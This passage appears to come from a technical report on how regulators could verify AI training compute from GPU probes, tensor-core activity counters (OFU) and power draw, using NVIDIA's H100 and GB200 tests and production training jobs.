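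The memory probe used a 60 GB block on an H100 with 96 GB of memory. Moving the block to the host's memory added more than 350 milliseconds, which was easy to detect. The 48 GB model triggered the same kind of delay because it did not fit beside the block. The 2 GB and 9 GB models did fit. This probe therefore detects a shortage of memory, and a model that uses less than about 36 GB could run at any speed without triggering it.

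### What a slower reply means

None of the four probes counts the other workload's operations or gives a calibrated utilization level, so their results are best read as signs of activity.

How much a model slows the sequential probe depends on which units of the chip the two programs compete for. Llama-2 used the most memory of the three models on the T4 but slowed this probe least. Monfared and colleagues explain that some models rely more on tensor cores and others on the general-purpose cores that the probe needs.

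The matrix probe's slowdown increased with model size, but it doesn't measure operations. Suppose the 72-billion-parameter model served one request at a time. The GPU would have to read all 48 GB of weights for every token, so with a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s it could generate at most 70 tokens per second. At about 144 billion operations per token, that is 10 TFLOP/s, around 1% of the H100's 16-bit peak. The probe nevertheless took twice as long as on an idle GPU. A verifier who took this to mean that the model used half of the tensor cores' capacity could overestimate its operations by a factor of about 50.

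A verifier who knows the probe's settings can infer something about the probe's own operations from correct answers. In the matrix probe, the GPU multiplies a pair of matrices, hashes the result and tries again until the hash is low enough. The paper's appendix gives the average number of attempts as 2^d, where d is the difficulty. At a difficulty of 10 with 32,768-wide matrices, the GPU would average 1,024 multiplications of 7.0×10^13 operations each. An H100 would need at least 73 seconds for this at its 16-bit peak, but the reported mean for these settings without a competing model was 1.3 seconds in one experiment and 2.3 in another. At least one setting must differ from the description, so a verifier could not use the published settings to convert solve times into operations.

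Fast replies to a probe could show that a GPU is running little other work, provided the probe keeps the whole GPU busy and the operator can't run it elsewhere. Monfared and colleagues try to make it hard to run the probe on a different type of processor, but accept that another GPU of the same model could run it. An operator could therefore use an undeclared H100 to run probes meant for a busy H100.

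An operator could also evade a short compute probe by pausing the undeclared job when the task arrives and resuming it after replying. Continuous probing would prevent this, but it uses extra power and slows legitimate work. The memory probe runs at random moments and uses almost no extra power, but its data permanently occupies most of the GPU's memory. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs", and they tested them only alongside text generation on single GPUs, not during training.

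## Tensor-core activity counters on matrix multiplications

NVIDIA's monitoring software, DCGM, reads a counter that measures how much of the time a GPU's tensor cores were working, which a kernel's duration alone does not show. In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* introduced Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), which estimates utilization from this counter. For isolated matrix products, the estimate is usually within a few percentage points of the true value. Converting it into a number of operations requires knowing the numeric format, which the counter does not record.

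### From active cycles to operations

The counter measures tensor activity, the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were executing instructions. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a page in the DCGM manual, defines it as an average over a time interval and over all of a GPU's SMs. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the SMs were fully active throughout the interval, that all of them were fully active for a fifth of it, or some mixture, and the operation count would be the same in each case.

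NVIDIA derives OFU in three steps:

1. In a given format, a tensor core can perform a fixed number of operations per cycle. If every active cycle reaches that number, the share of active cycles equals operations per cycle divided by the peak per cycle.
2. A GPU's peak rate assumes its maximum clock. At a lower clock, each cycle still does the same work, but there are fewer cycles per second.
3. Multiplying tensor activity by the clock ratio therefore gives the actual rate divided by the peak rate:

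OFU = tensor activity × (current clock ÷ maximum clock)

Suppose an H100's tensor cores are active in 50% of cycles while its clock runs at 1,464 MHz, 80% of the 1,830 MHz maximum for tensor work. OFU is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, so in a 16-bit format the GPU performs about 396 TFLOP/s. A verifier gets the total from

operations = OFU × peak rate × time × number of GPUs

OFU does not need the number of operations per tensor instruction, which made instruction counts easy to get wrong. The first step instead assumes that active cycles run at the full rate. Stashuk and colleagues' cycle counts for a B200 attention kernel are consistent with that assumption.

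The clock ratio can make a large difference. In one example from NVIDIA's manual, a test program keeps an A100's tensor cores active in about 93% of cycles and reaches about 253 TFLOP/s. Multiplying 93% by the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s gives 290 TFLOP/s, which is 15% too high. A clock speed of about 1,230 MHz instead of the maximum 1,410 MHz would explain the gap, but the example doesn't include the clock speed.

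### Which maximum clock to use

The maximum clock in the formula has to match the one behind the peak rate. A GPU's peak rate is

peak rate = number of SMs × operations per SM per cycle × maximum clock

In *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, users calculated the clock speeds on which published peak rates are based. The table combines their results with those in NVIDIA's OFU paper. The H100 comes as an SXM module, which is used in the 10,000-GPU example, and as a slower PCIe card. The GB200 belongs to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation.

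| GPU | SMs | 16-bit operations per SM per cycle | Clock for tensor work | Peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 PCIe | 80 | 1,024 | 1,367 MHz | 112 TFLOP/s |
| A100 | 108 | 2,048 | 1,410 MHz | 312 TFLOP/s |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 4,096 | 1,620 MHz | 756 TFLOP/s |
| H100 SXM | 132 | 4,096 | 1,830 MHz | 989 TFLOP/s |
| GB200 | 148 | 8,192 | 2,062 MHz | 2,500 TFLOP/s |

The H100 SXM has a general maximum clock of 1,980 MHz, but its tensor cores reach only 1,830 MHz in FP8, FP16, BF16 and TF32. The published peak of 989 TFLOP/s uses the lower clock. If a verifier divides the current clock by 1,980 MHz and multiplies by 989 TFLOP/s, the result is about 8% too low. For the run on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization, this error would reduce the estimate from 1.03×10^25 to 9.5×10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold.

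A verifier can avoid this mistake by leaving the maximum clock out. It appears in both OFU and the peak rate, so it cancels:

operations per GPU = tensor activity × current clock × SMs × operations per SM per cycle × time

The figure for operations per cycle still has to match the exact GPU model. One user in the thread calculated 309.7 TFLOP/s for the RTX A6000, a workstation card, by assuming that its tensor cores were as fast per cycle as the A100's. NVIDIA's figure is 154.8 TFLOP/s. The edition of a document can also matter, because an early version of NVIDIA's H100 white paper lists the clock as not finalised and gives a preliminary 16-bit peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s.

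NVIDIA has not published a separate tensor-core clock for the GB200, so the OFU paper uses the general maximum of 2,062 MHz. That choice seems sound because it reproduces the published peak.

### Noise in the clock readings

DCGM averages tensor activity over each interval, but its clock reading is a single sample, and the clock can change many times per second. NVIDIA's engineers sampled an H100's clock 1,000 times per second while the GPU repeatedly multiplied two 16,384-wide BF16 matrices. The clock averaged 1,352 MHz but ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz. A single reading could therefore make OFU up to 11% too low or 15% too high. Ignoring the clock reading and assuming the full 1,830 MHz would overstate the rate by 35%.

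Clocks also fall on GPUs with lower power limits. In short tests by Chips and Cheese, a hardware review site, an H100 PCIe card dropped to 1,395 MHz, just under 80% of its general maximum and 86% of its tensor-core maximum. An A100 held its maximum of 1,410 MHz.

Averaging many readings removes most of this noise. To test this, the engineers recorded activity and clock once per second during 3,000 seconds of FP16 matrix multiplication on a GB200, then kept only one reading in every 5 to 30. They tested three matrix sizes and a workload that switched between two of them every ten seconds. With 30 seconds between readings, OFU stayed within 0.22 percentage points of the one-second result with 95% confidence, at an OFU of about 55%. The one-second readings were also single samples, so the test measured only the extra error from sampling less often.

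None of these workloads paused, as training does when GPUs wait for data. The clock may rise during a pause, but this should not bias OFU, because activity is a share of cycles:

(active cycles ÷ all cycles) × (all cycles ÷ time) = active cycles ÷ time

The second factor is the average clock. With enough random samples, the measured average approaches the true one, as long as the sampling doesn't synchronize with the training loop. One reading every 30 seconds for 30 days gives 86,400 readings per GPU, so random clock noise would barely affect the total.

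Collection settings can cause larger errors. The hardware averages tensor activity over at most 30 seconds, so NVIDIA recommends reading it at least every 30 seconds. Some GPUs cannot collect certain counters at the same time, so DCGM alternates between them. According to the DCGM manual, alternating at high frequency can return zeros. A verifier who mistook these for idle time would underestimate the work.

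### Tile padding in a matrix product

A matrix-multiplication kernel divides the output into tiles of, for example, 256×160 entries and assigns each to a block of threads. These tiles are larger than those of a single tensor instruction. If the matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles, the kernel pads the last ones with zeros and computes them in full. The tensor cores are just as active when they process this padding, so OFU includes it.

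For tiles of T_M rows and T_N columns, which the kernel works through in steps of T_K along the shared dimension, the OFU paper gives the padded size as

M_eff = ⌈M ÷ T_M⌉ × T_M

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The same rule gives N_eff and K_eff, and the kernel executes 2 × M_eff × N_eff × K_eff operations.

When a kernel multiplies two 4,096-wide square matrices using 256×160 tiles, the rows fill exactly 16 tiles, but the columns need 25.6, which rounds up to 26 and pads that dimension to 4,160. The shared dimension needs no padding because the kernel processes it in steps of 64, which divide 4,096 evenly. The kernel executes 139.6 billion operations instead of 137.4 billion, or 1.6% more. A verifier who uses this product to test a counter should therefore find out which tile the kernel uses before calculating the expected reading.

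Recent kernels also group blocks into clusters that share data, and round the number of tiles up to a whole number of clusters. For example, a matrix with 4,352 rows fills exactly 17 rows of tiles, but a kernel with clusters two tiles tall computes 18, which is 5.9% more.

To measure padding on real kernels, NVIDIA's engineers ran single products on an H100 and a GB200 under Nsight Compute and compared the counted operations with 2MNK. They used square matrices from 128 to 16,384 wide in steps of 128, plus about 1,000 random sizes:

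| Matrix width | Extra operations executed |
|---|---|
| At least 4,096, multiple of 128 | 2–3% on average, up to about 9% |
| At least 4,096, random | About 5% on average, up to about 12% |
| Below 512 | Sometimes more than 50% |

The numeric format mattered mainly because cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, uses different kernels for different formats. On the GB200, it used the nvJet kernel family for FP16, FP8 and the 4-bit NVFP4, and all three had nearly the same padding, about 2–4% for matrices wider than 4,096. For TF32, it used older kernel families, whose padding reached 33% for small matrices and fell more slowly as the matrices grew.

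An nvJet kernel's name contains its tile and cluster sizes. For example, `nvjet_sm90_hsh_256x160_64x4_2x1` has a 256×160 tile and a 2×1 cluster. The engineers used such names and the matrix dimensions to predict the executed operations, and came within 1,000 FLOP of the profiler's count in every case they tested. For the 4,096-wide product, an error of 1,000 FLOP would be less than one part in 100 million. A kernel timeline with names and shapes can therefore give the executed count without a profiler, provided the operator hasn't altered the names. The method doesn't work for the two older families because their names leave out some of the sizes.

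### Narrow matrices and partly filled chips

Padding can be much larger when one dimension is small. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives an example with 128×128 tiles in which 0.39% more required work leads to 50% more executed operations. Adding one column to a 256×256 output would have this effect.

Text generation often produces narrow matrices because the model processes only a few tokens at a time. *Tilus* (2025), which presents a programming language for low-precision kernels, profiled kernels from another system, Ladder, and found that padding led to as many as eight times more tensor instructions than necessary. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports a similar problem in a physics simulation on a GB200, where cuBLAS chose a 32×32 tile for a product only 16 columns wide. The kernel executed 3.66 times as many instructions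 of all kinds as one with a 16-wide tile. Correcting for padding with an average from large square matrices would therefore work poorly for a cluster that mostly generates synthetic data.

OFU correctly accounts for another tiling effect, which occurs when the tiles don't divide evenly among the SMs. An A100 has 108 SMs, and with 256×128 tiles each SM works on one tile at a time. In an example from NVIDIA's guide, widening a matrix slightly raises the number of tiles from 108 to 117. The extra nine tiles need a second round, in which most SMs are idle, so the kernel takes about twice as long but executes only 8% more operations. An estimate from duration alone would roughly double, but tensor activity falls during the second round, so OFU still reflects the executed operations.

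### Accuracy on 3,500 matrix products

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* tested OFU on matrix multiplications with known operation counts. For each of seven combinations of GPU and format, the engineers generated 500 multiplications with random dimensions, all multiples of 16 (or 128 for NVFP4). They repeated each one for five minutes while NVIDIA's Nsight Systems sampled tensor activity and clock 10,000 times per second. They used MFU as the reference value, calculating it from the operation count (2MNK), the measured speed and the peak rate.

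They then ran each product once under Nsight Compute to count the executed operations, and used the count to remove the padding:

corrected OFU = OFU × 2MNK ÷ executed operations

The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points and the share of products with an error of at most two points:

| GPU and format | Raw error | Raw, within 2 points | Corrected error | Corrected, within 2 points |
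|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 64% | 0.06 | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 44% | 0.50 | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 73% | 0.07 | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 86% | 1.04 | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 65% | 1.03 | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 96% | 0.70 | 100% |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 87% | 1.15 | 95% |

On the H100, padding explains almost all of the error in FP16 and FP8. This is good evidence for the derivation's assumption that tensor cores run at their full rate during active cycles in cuBLAS kernels.

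The correction helps much less on the GB200, and in FP8 it makes the average error slightly larger. Corrected OFU there is about one point too low, which the engineers think probably comes from the overhead of sampling so often. In the raw figures, padding raises OFU and hides part of this error. A wrong maximum clock could not be the cause, because OFU and the reference MFU both divide by it.

The test conditions also differed from those in a data centre. The test used Nsight Systems at 10,000 samples per second, whereas routine monitoring uses DCGM, which samples once per second by default and at most ten times per second. Each run repeated one matrix product for five minutes, without attention, network traffic or pauses. NVIDIA's comparison with production training jobs is a harder test.

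### What the correction costs

To correct OFU for a training run, a verifier needs a separate profiler pass, or kernel names and shapes where those are enough. Profiling a few steps could give a padding ratio for the whole run. But the operator cannot run Nsight Compute and collect DCGM's activity counters at the same time, because both need the same hardware. The operator has to pause DCGM's collection for the whole machine, and the affected counters return blank values until it resumes, so a verifier would need to know the reason for the gap in the telemetry.

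The profiler pass also gives the number of operations per step, which the verifier could multiply by the number of steps in the operator's logs to get a total. OFU is still useful because it covers the whole run, including any steps missing from the logs. If the logs omitted a tenth of the steps, the OFU total would be about 11% higher than the total from the logs.

### Percentage points and relative error

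An error in utilization, stated in percentage points, understates the relative error in the operation count. An error of two points changes the count by 4% at 50% utilization, 8% at 25%, and 20% at 10%. If the 10,000 H100s ran at 25% utilization for 30 days, the total would be 6.4×10^24 FLOP, and an error of two points would change it by 5.1×10^23 FLOP.

These figures may be too pessimistic for runs with low utilization. Padding adds a fixed share of the useful work, so 5% padding adds 2.5 percentage points at 50% utilization but only 1.25 at 25%. If all errors shrank in proportion to utilization, the relative error would be the same at any utilization, but the GB200's unexplained percentage point of error might not shrink. Until someone tests that, a verifier should use the larger relative error, which at 25% utilization is still well within the Commission's 30% margin.

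### One reading, several operation counts

The numeric format can change the total far more than any of these errors. A tensor core that is active in 40% of cycles has the same OFU in every format, but it performs twice as many operations per cycle in FP8 as in BF16. One GPU running for an hour at an OFU of 40% performs:

| Format | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 7.1×10^17 | 1.8×10^18 |
| BF16 or FP16 | 1.4×10^18 | 3.6×10^18 |
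| FP8 | 2.8×10^18 | 7.2×10^18 |
| NVFP4 | Not supported | 1.4×10^19 |

The same OFU reading can therefore correspond to compute totals that differ by a factor of four on the H100 and eight on the GB200. This lets engineers compare how busy GPUs are without knowing what each job runs, but it also means that an operator could halve a verifier's estimate by declaring FP8 training as BF16.

If the verifier knows the format, OFU can recover the difference in speed fairly well. On a GB200, for matrices at least 4,096 wide, NVIDIA's engineers compared each format's speed with TF32's:

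| Format | Measured speed relative to TF32 | Relative speed calculated from OFU |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| FP8 | 3.27 | 3.51 |
| NVFP4 | 6.10 | 6.75 |

The calculated values are 4%, 7% and 11% too high. Shorter formats need extra scaling factors for each tile, which partly explains why their measured speedups fall short of the theoretical 2x, 4x and 8x.

Many training runs mix number formats, so the verifier needs the share of active tensor time spent in each. If an H100 splits its active tensor time equally between BF16 and FP8, an hour at 40% tensor activity comes to 2.1×10^18 operations. Nsight Compute's per-format counters can provide these shares for profiled steps, but the verifier must assume that the rest of the run used the same mix.

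The declared format may also differ from the one the chip used. The OFU paper notes that cuBLAS can run TF32 products with kernels that heavily use the FP16 hardware. The DCGM counter also includes integer matrix instructions, which keep the tensor cores active but are not floating-point operations.

An analyst can also easily use a sparse peak rate by mistake, which doubles the compute estimate for an ordinary workload. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 with sparsity, almost exactly the FP8 peak without sparsity.

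### Arithmetic outside the tensor cores

OFU leaves out everything that runs on the general-purpose cores. NVIDIA's engineers call this omission negligible because matrix products account for 99.8% of the operations in a transformer encoder layer. That figure comes from Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, who studied one layer of BERT-large, a text model with a width of 1,024, while training it on texts of 512 tokens. They calculated the operations and measured the time in PyTorch on V100 GPUs:

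| Type of work | Share of operations | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalisation and softmax | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Entry-by-entry steps | 0.03% | 13.5% |

The figure should also hold for larger language models. A layer four times as wide needs 16 times as many operations for the products with its weights, but only about four times as many for entry-by-entry steps. Longer texts should also have little effect on the figure, because softmax adds little to attention's operation count.

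The claim is weaker when matrix products run outside the tensor cores. For example, OFU would have been zero for every matrix product in Chu and Li's FP32 profile of GPT-2. Matrix products in low-precision formats can also run outside the tensor cores. For batches of fewer than 16, some of the Ladder kernels profiled in *Tilus* ran entirely on general-purpose cores and kept those cores' multiply-add units 40.5% busy.

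The speed of the general-purpose cores limits how much work OFU can miss. An H100 can perform 67 TFLOP/s of ordinary FP32 arithmetic, according to NVIDIA's datasheet, or about 7% of its 16-bit tensor peak. Over 30 days, OFU could therefore miss at most 1.7×10^24 FP32 operations on 10,000 H100s, about a sixth of the EU threshold. The general-purpose cores are roughly twice as fast in FP16, at 120 TFLOP/s according to NVIDIA's preliminary specifications, which would raise the limit to 3.1×10^24 operations.

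No realistic training run would come close to these limits, but they matter to a verifier trying to prove that a cluster stayed below a threshold. Kernel timelines limited the same cluster's tensor-core work to 7.7×10^24 FLOP. Adding the FP32 limit brings the total to 9.4×10^24, still below the EU threshold, but adding the FP16 limit instead brings it to 1.08×10^25, above the threshold. The verifier could rule out that case with DCGM's separate activity counters for FP16 and FP32 work, although some GPUs cannot collect the FP16 and tensor counters at the same time.

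## Tensor-core activity counters on production training jobs

NVIDIA tested Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU) in production by comparing it with the utilization that 608 training jobs reported. The two figures were close for most large jobs but far apart for some smaller ones. In several of the cases with the largest gaps, the error was in the reported figure rather than in OFU.

### Two weeks of jobs on H100s

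One reason NVIDIA wanted a hardware measure was that few workloads on its internal clusters reported MFU. According to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, those that did accounted for only about 20% of GPU-hours, because each team had to add the calculation to its own code.

The 608 jobs ran between 27 August and 10 September 2025 on 8 to 5,888 H100s each. They came from 26 users in one research group and covered 80 configurations. All of them used Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large language models on many GPUs, which counts operations based on the model's architecture. A logging tool calculated MFU from this count, the training time and the H100's 16-bit peak rate. For OFU, the engineers collected tensor activity and clock speed every 30 seconds and averaged them over each job's GPUs and full training period.

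OFU and MFU differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. The difference was at most 10 points for 79.4% of jobs and more than 20 points for 6.7%. The correlation between the two was 0.53, so a linear relationship accounts for only 28% (0.53²) of the variation between jobs. Even a correlation of 1 would not mean that the two measures were equal, since OFU could always be half of MFU.

The engineers then examined the jobs with the largest differences and found two errors in how Megatron-LM counted operations. Excluding the 82 affected jobs raised the correlation to 0.78. This figure is somewhat inflated, because removing the largest disagreements raises a correlation whatever their cause. Correcting the counts and keeping those jobs in the comparison would have been a fairer test. Of the remaining 526 jobs, about 88 (16.7%) still differed by more than 10 points.

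### Errors by job size

The last column of this table divides each group's average difference by its average MFU, to allow a rough comparison with the Commission's 30% margin:

| GPUs | Jobs | Average MFU | Average difference from OFU, in points | Difference relative to MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7% | 7.5 | 26% |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 | 9% |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3% | 4.5 | 19% |
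| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 | 45% |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 | 12% |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 0.3 | 2% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 | 11% |

Every group with at least 512 GPUs has an average difference of 15% or less. This is encouraging for a verifier, who cares most about large runs. Weighting each job by its number of GPUs lowers the overall average from 6.2 to 3.7 points. Weighting by GPU-hours would be even better, but NVIDIA did not publish how long the jobs ran.

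Job size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since OFU and MFU agreed well for the 64-GPU jobs and badly for the 256-GPU jobs. The 16-GPU group is the strangest because its difference of 12.2 points has a standard deviation of only 2.0, which suggests a systematic cause. NVIDIA doesn't explain the difference or say which figure was higher. If OFU was higher, full recomputation could account for about 8 of the 12 points. If MFU was higher, it was about twice OFU, as you would expect if the jobs had computed in FP8, because the study divided every job's speed by the 16-bit peak.

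### Equal averages, unequal jobs

Across the 608 jobs, MFU averaged 25.1% and OFU averaged 25.0%. This close match doesn't show that the two measures agree on individual jobs, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if two jobs each have an OFU of 25% but report MFUs of 40% and 10%, both averages are 25% even though the measures differ by 15 points on each job.

The match between average MFU and average OFU may depend on the counting errors. If the 288-GPU jobs all overreported MFU, replacing their MFU with OFU would lower the overall average MFU by 1.9 points, to 23.2%. An average OFU somewhat above average MFU would also be easier to explain than a match, because OFU includes padding and recomputation.

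The average also does not show that the estimate of the group's total compute was accurate, because it gives an 8-GPU job the same weight as a 5,888-GPU job. At the same utilization, the larger job performs 736 times as many operations in the same time.

### Three reported figures that were off

NVIDIA's engineers traced three large disagreements to the formulas behind the reported figures. The video model was a separate case, outside the 608 jobs.

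| Model | Reported MFU | OFU | MFU after the formula changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert model, 288 H100s | 54.27% | 25.58% | 18.45% |
| Hybrid Mamba model | 24.51% | 15.56% | 17.8–18.0% in later runs, with OFU at 18.5–18.7% |
| Video model, 256 GB200s | 26% | 34% | 33% |

The expert model had 16 billion parameters and looked like one of the most efficient jobs on the clusters. Before sending tokens to its experts, it compressed each one from 2,048 numbers to 512, which cuts the operations in the experts' matrix products to a quarter. Megatron-LM's formula used the full 2,048 and so overstated the model's total about threefold. On the example cluster of 10,000 H100s, 30 days at 54.27% utilization would come to 1.39×10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the corrected utilization of 18.45% would give 4.7×10^24, less than half the threshold.

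OFU is still 39% higher than the corrected MFU of 18.45%. Full recomputation would raise that figure to 24.6%, and 4% padding would account for the remaining gap, but the study does not report whether the job used recomputation. OFU therefore revealed a very large error but did not confirm the corrected count.

The hybrid model combined attention, ordinary feed-forward layers, expert layers and Mamba layers, which use scans to carry a running summary of the text. Megatron-LM counted every layer as attention plus an ordinary feed-forward block. After developers gave each type of layer its own formula, MFU and OFU agreed to within one percentage point. The later runs used a similar but not identical model, so the comparison is not a strict before-and-after test.

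The video model's figures disagree because its operators repeated the forward pass to save memory, and the reported MFU of 26% leaves out the repeated work. NVIDIA's engineers treat the omission as a mistake and added that work. But MFU excludes recomputation by definition, and EU rules also let providers leave it out, so 26% is the better figure for a legal total. A verifier who used the uncorrected OFU of 34% would overstate the model operations by 31%.

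These developers had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and they relied on their software's formulas. An honest provider could therefore declare a total that is wrong by a factor of three, so a verifier who finds such a gap should check the formula before suspecting fraud.

### Which direction the gap runs

*Measuring MFU and job performance*, a guide from the GPU rental company CoreWeave, treats tensor activity as an upper bound on MFU for training that relies on tensor cores. The useful matrix arithmetic done on the tensor cores cannot exceed the total they perform. OFU gives a tighter bound because it also accounts for a reduced clock.

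A reported MFU well above OFU therefore strongly suggests an error in the operation count, the declared format or the peak rate. A smaller excess may come from counting conventions, such as counting attention in full despite a causal mask.

A reported MFU below OFU is much harder to interpret, and it is the gap a developer would produce by under-reporting compute to stay under a threshold. If OFU is 34% and the declared MFU is 26%, the operator may have recomputed the forward pass or hidden almost a quarter of the job's operations. Both would produce the same figures, so the verifier would need a kernel timeline that shows the repeated matrix products to tell them apart.

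Low utilization can also have a mundane cause that OFU does not identify. Engineers training a robot model on 256 H100s noticed that OFU was unexpectedly low and recorded a trace with PyTorch's profiler. Someone had left on a debugging setting that made the CPUs check every exchange of data between GPUs, while the tensor cores sat mostly idle. Turning it off raised OFU by a factor of 2.5. Before the fix, an estimate of the job's compute from chip-hours and a typical utilization would have been far too high. Using the measured OFU instead would have corrected the estimate, even if no one knew the cause.

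### Thirty days on 6,144 GPUs

NVIDIA also followed one pretraining run on 6,144 GB200s. The model combined mixture-of-experts layers, Mamba layers and attention, and the run mixed the BF16, FP8 and 4-bit NVFP4 formats. The comparison covers 711 hours split into 174 jobs. It includes only jobs that used all 6,144 GPUs and had both OFU data and speed reports at least every 90 seconds.

Calculating MFU for mixed formats requires a combined peak rate. The engineers used a harmonic mean weighted by operations:

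effective peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ that format's peak)

Suppose half the operations are in BF16, with a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, and half are in NVFP4, with a peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s. The effective peak is 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 2,500 + 0.5 ÷ 10,000), or 4,000 TFLOP/s. The denominator is the time the chip would need if it ran each half at full speed. An ordinary average would give 6,250 TFLOP/s, which is too high because the chip would spend four-fifths of its time on the BF16 half.

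OFU and MFU had a correlation of 0.718 when compared point by point, and 0.977 after the engineers averaged each measure over each job. They attribute the increase to averaging, which smooths out clock noise and short workload phases. The job-level figure is more relevant to a verifier who wants a monthly total, because that requires averages over long periods.

OFU also tracked MFU when the number format changed during the run. While debugging, the developers sometimes switched to BF16 alone. Operations per second stayed about the same, but BF16 has a lower peak rate, so MFU rose. OFU rose too, and in both modes the two measures agreed to within one percentage point on average.

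This is the best evidence so far that OFU works on a large run, but it has three limitations. First, all 174 jobs belong to one training run and presumably share one operation formula, so an error that inflated every count by the same factor would not affect the correlation. Second, switching formats may have produced one cluster of jobs with high utilization and another with low, which can give a high correlation overall even if the two measures are barely correlated within either cluster. Third, the agreement within a point is more reassuring, but its relative error is unknown because NVIDIA plotted both measures relative to average MFU and did not publish the absolute level.

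When the format changed, tensor activity rose although the amount of arithmetic stayed the same, so a verifier who assumed a constant format would have inferred extra work that never took place. The operator supplied both the share of each format and the MFU used as the reference.

### Software formulas as the reference

In the tests on isolated matrix products, NVIDIA's engineers knew the correct operation count. For production jobs they had only Megatron-LM's estimate, and they did not count executed instructions with a profiler to settle disagreements. When the counter-based figure and the estimate differ, the comparison alone cannot show which one is wrong.

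Other NVIDIA software shows how many judgement calls such an estimate contains. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.utils.flops_formulas* (2025) contains the formulas for NeMo RL, a library for reinforcement learning. The 608 jobs did not necessarily use the same formulas, but the file has several inconsistencies:

- The attention term for the Mixtral and Nemotron model families is twice the one for Llama.
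- The general formula for language models assumes that half the layers of any expert model are expert layers, which a comment calls a "simplified assumption". It leaves out shared experts, which process every token.
- The formula for hybrid models recognises attention, Mamba and feed-forward layers. A layer marked as any other type, such as an expert layer, adds nothing.
- The hybrid formula also gives only half the textbook count for a simple feed-forward layer. For the feed-forward block in the section on kernel timelines, it would give 3.30×10^12 operations instead of 6.60×10^12. The Nemotron formula in the same file gives the full count.

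A newer set of formulas, NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.utils.flops_utils*, handles compressed experts like those in the 288-GPU job. It also multiplies the Mamba scan by 21, where NeMo RL uses 6. The scan is a small part of the layer, so with a layer width of 4,096, an inner width of 8,192 and a state size of 128, the difference changes the layer's total by only about 2%.

The choice of peak rate can cause a larger error. The newer software uses 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100 by default, which is the FP8 peak. A user who kept this setting for a BF16 job would get half the correct MFU. In a worked example from NVIDIA's benchmark instructions, 128 H100s train a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model in FP8 at an MFU of 37.68%. Dividing the same speed by the BF16 peak would give 75.4%. Each GPU performs 746 trillion operations per second in both cases, so a verifier should ask for this achieved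 rate as well as the MFU.

A careful calculation can give two defensible answers, depending on which parts of the system it includes. *Innata-0* (2026), a report on a system that includes a text-to-video model, gives an MFU of 25.28% for the part being trained and 31.04% with the frozen video encoder included. The second figure implies 23% more operations. Both figures exclude recomputation and padding, and the developers scaled both up from samples on a single GPU. Tensor-core counters would include the encoder's matrix products whether or not the declared total did.

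### Tests by others and on other chips

NVIDIA designed the chips, the counters, the monitoring software and Megatron-LM, and its staff ran the comparison. They published results unfavourable to OFU, including the correlation of 0.53, and they had little reason to deceive themselves about an internal efficiency tool. Still, a government that did not trust NVIDIA would want someone else to repeat the comparison, and no outside group appears to have published a replication.

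The closest independent check is Wang and colleagues' work on the H20, which did not test tensor activity. Researchers with administrator rights on a few H100s could repeat more of NVIDIA's study without the company's data. They could train an open model, calculate its operation count from kernel shapes and compare the result with OFU.

Google's TPUs have no equivalent test either. *CCL-Bench 1.0* calculates their MFU by dividing the compiler's operation count by the time those operations were running, not by the full length of the step. Multiplying this MFU by the run's full length would overstate the total operation count if the chips were idle for part of it.

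The closest work for AMD's chips is *Chopper* (2025), a tool for analysing where training loses speed. On eight MI300X GPUs training Llama 3 8B, reduced clock speed lowered performance more than underuse of the matrix cores, AMD's counterpart to tensor cores. A version of OFU for these chips would therefore need the clock speed as well as the activity counter. *Chopper* cannot take continuous readings from an ordinary run, because it collects only two or three counters at a time and forces kernels to run one after another while collecting them.

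## Fitting operation counts to power draw on small training runs

In 2026, a researcher supported by the University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory published two studies of a formula that converts power readings into operation counts. The first used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer from NVIDIA, and the second used two V100 GPUs. On training jobs left out of the fitting, the estimates were typically off by about 5% on the Jetson and 10–15% on the V100s. Both studies read the power sensors built into the devices, so they did not test the formula on power measurements taken independently of the operator's machine.

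### From joules to operations

Much of the energy a GPU uses does no arithmetic. The estimator subtracts that part and divides the rest by the energy each operation needs:

operations = (net energy − memory energy − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per operation

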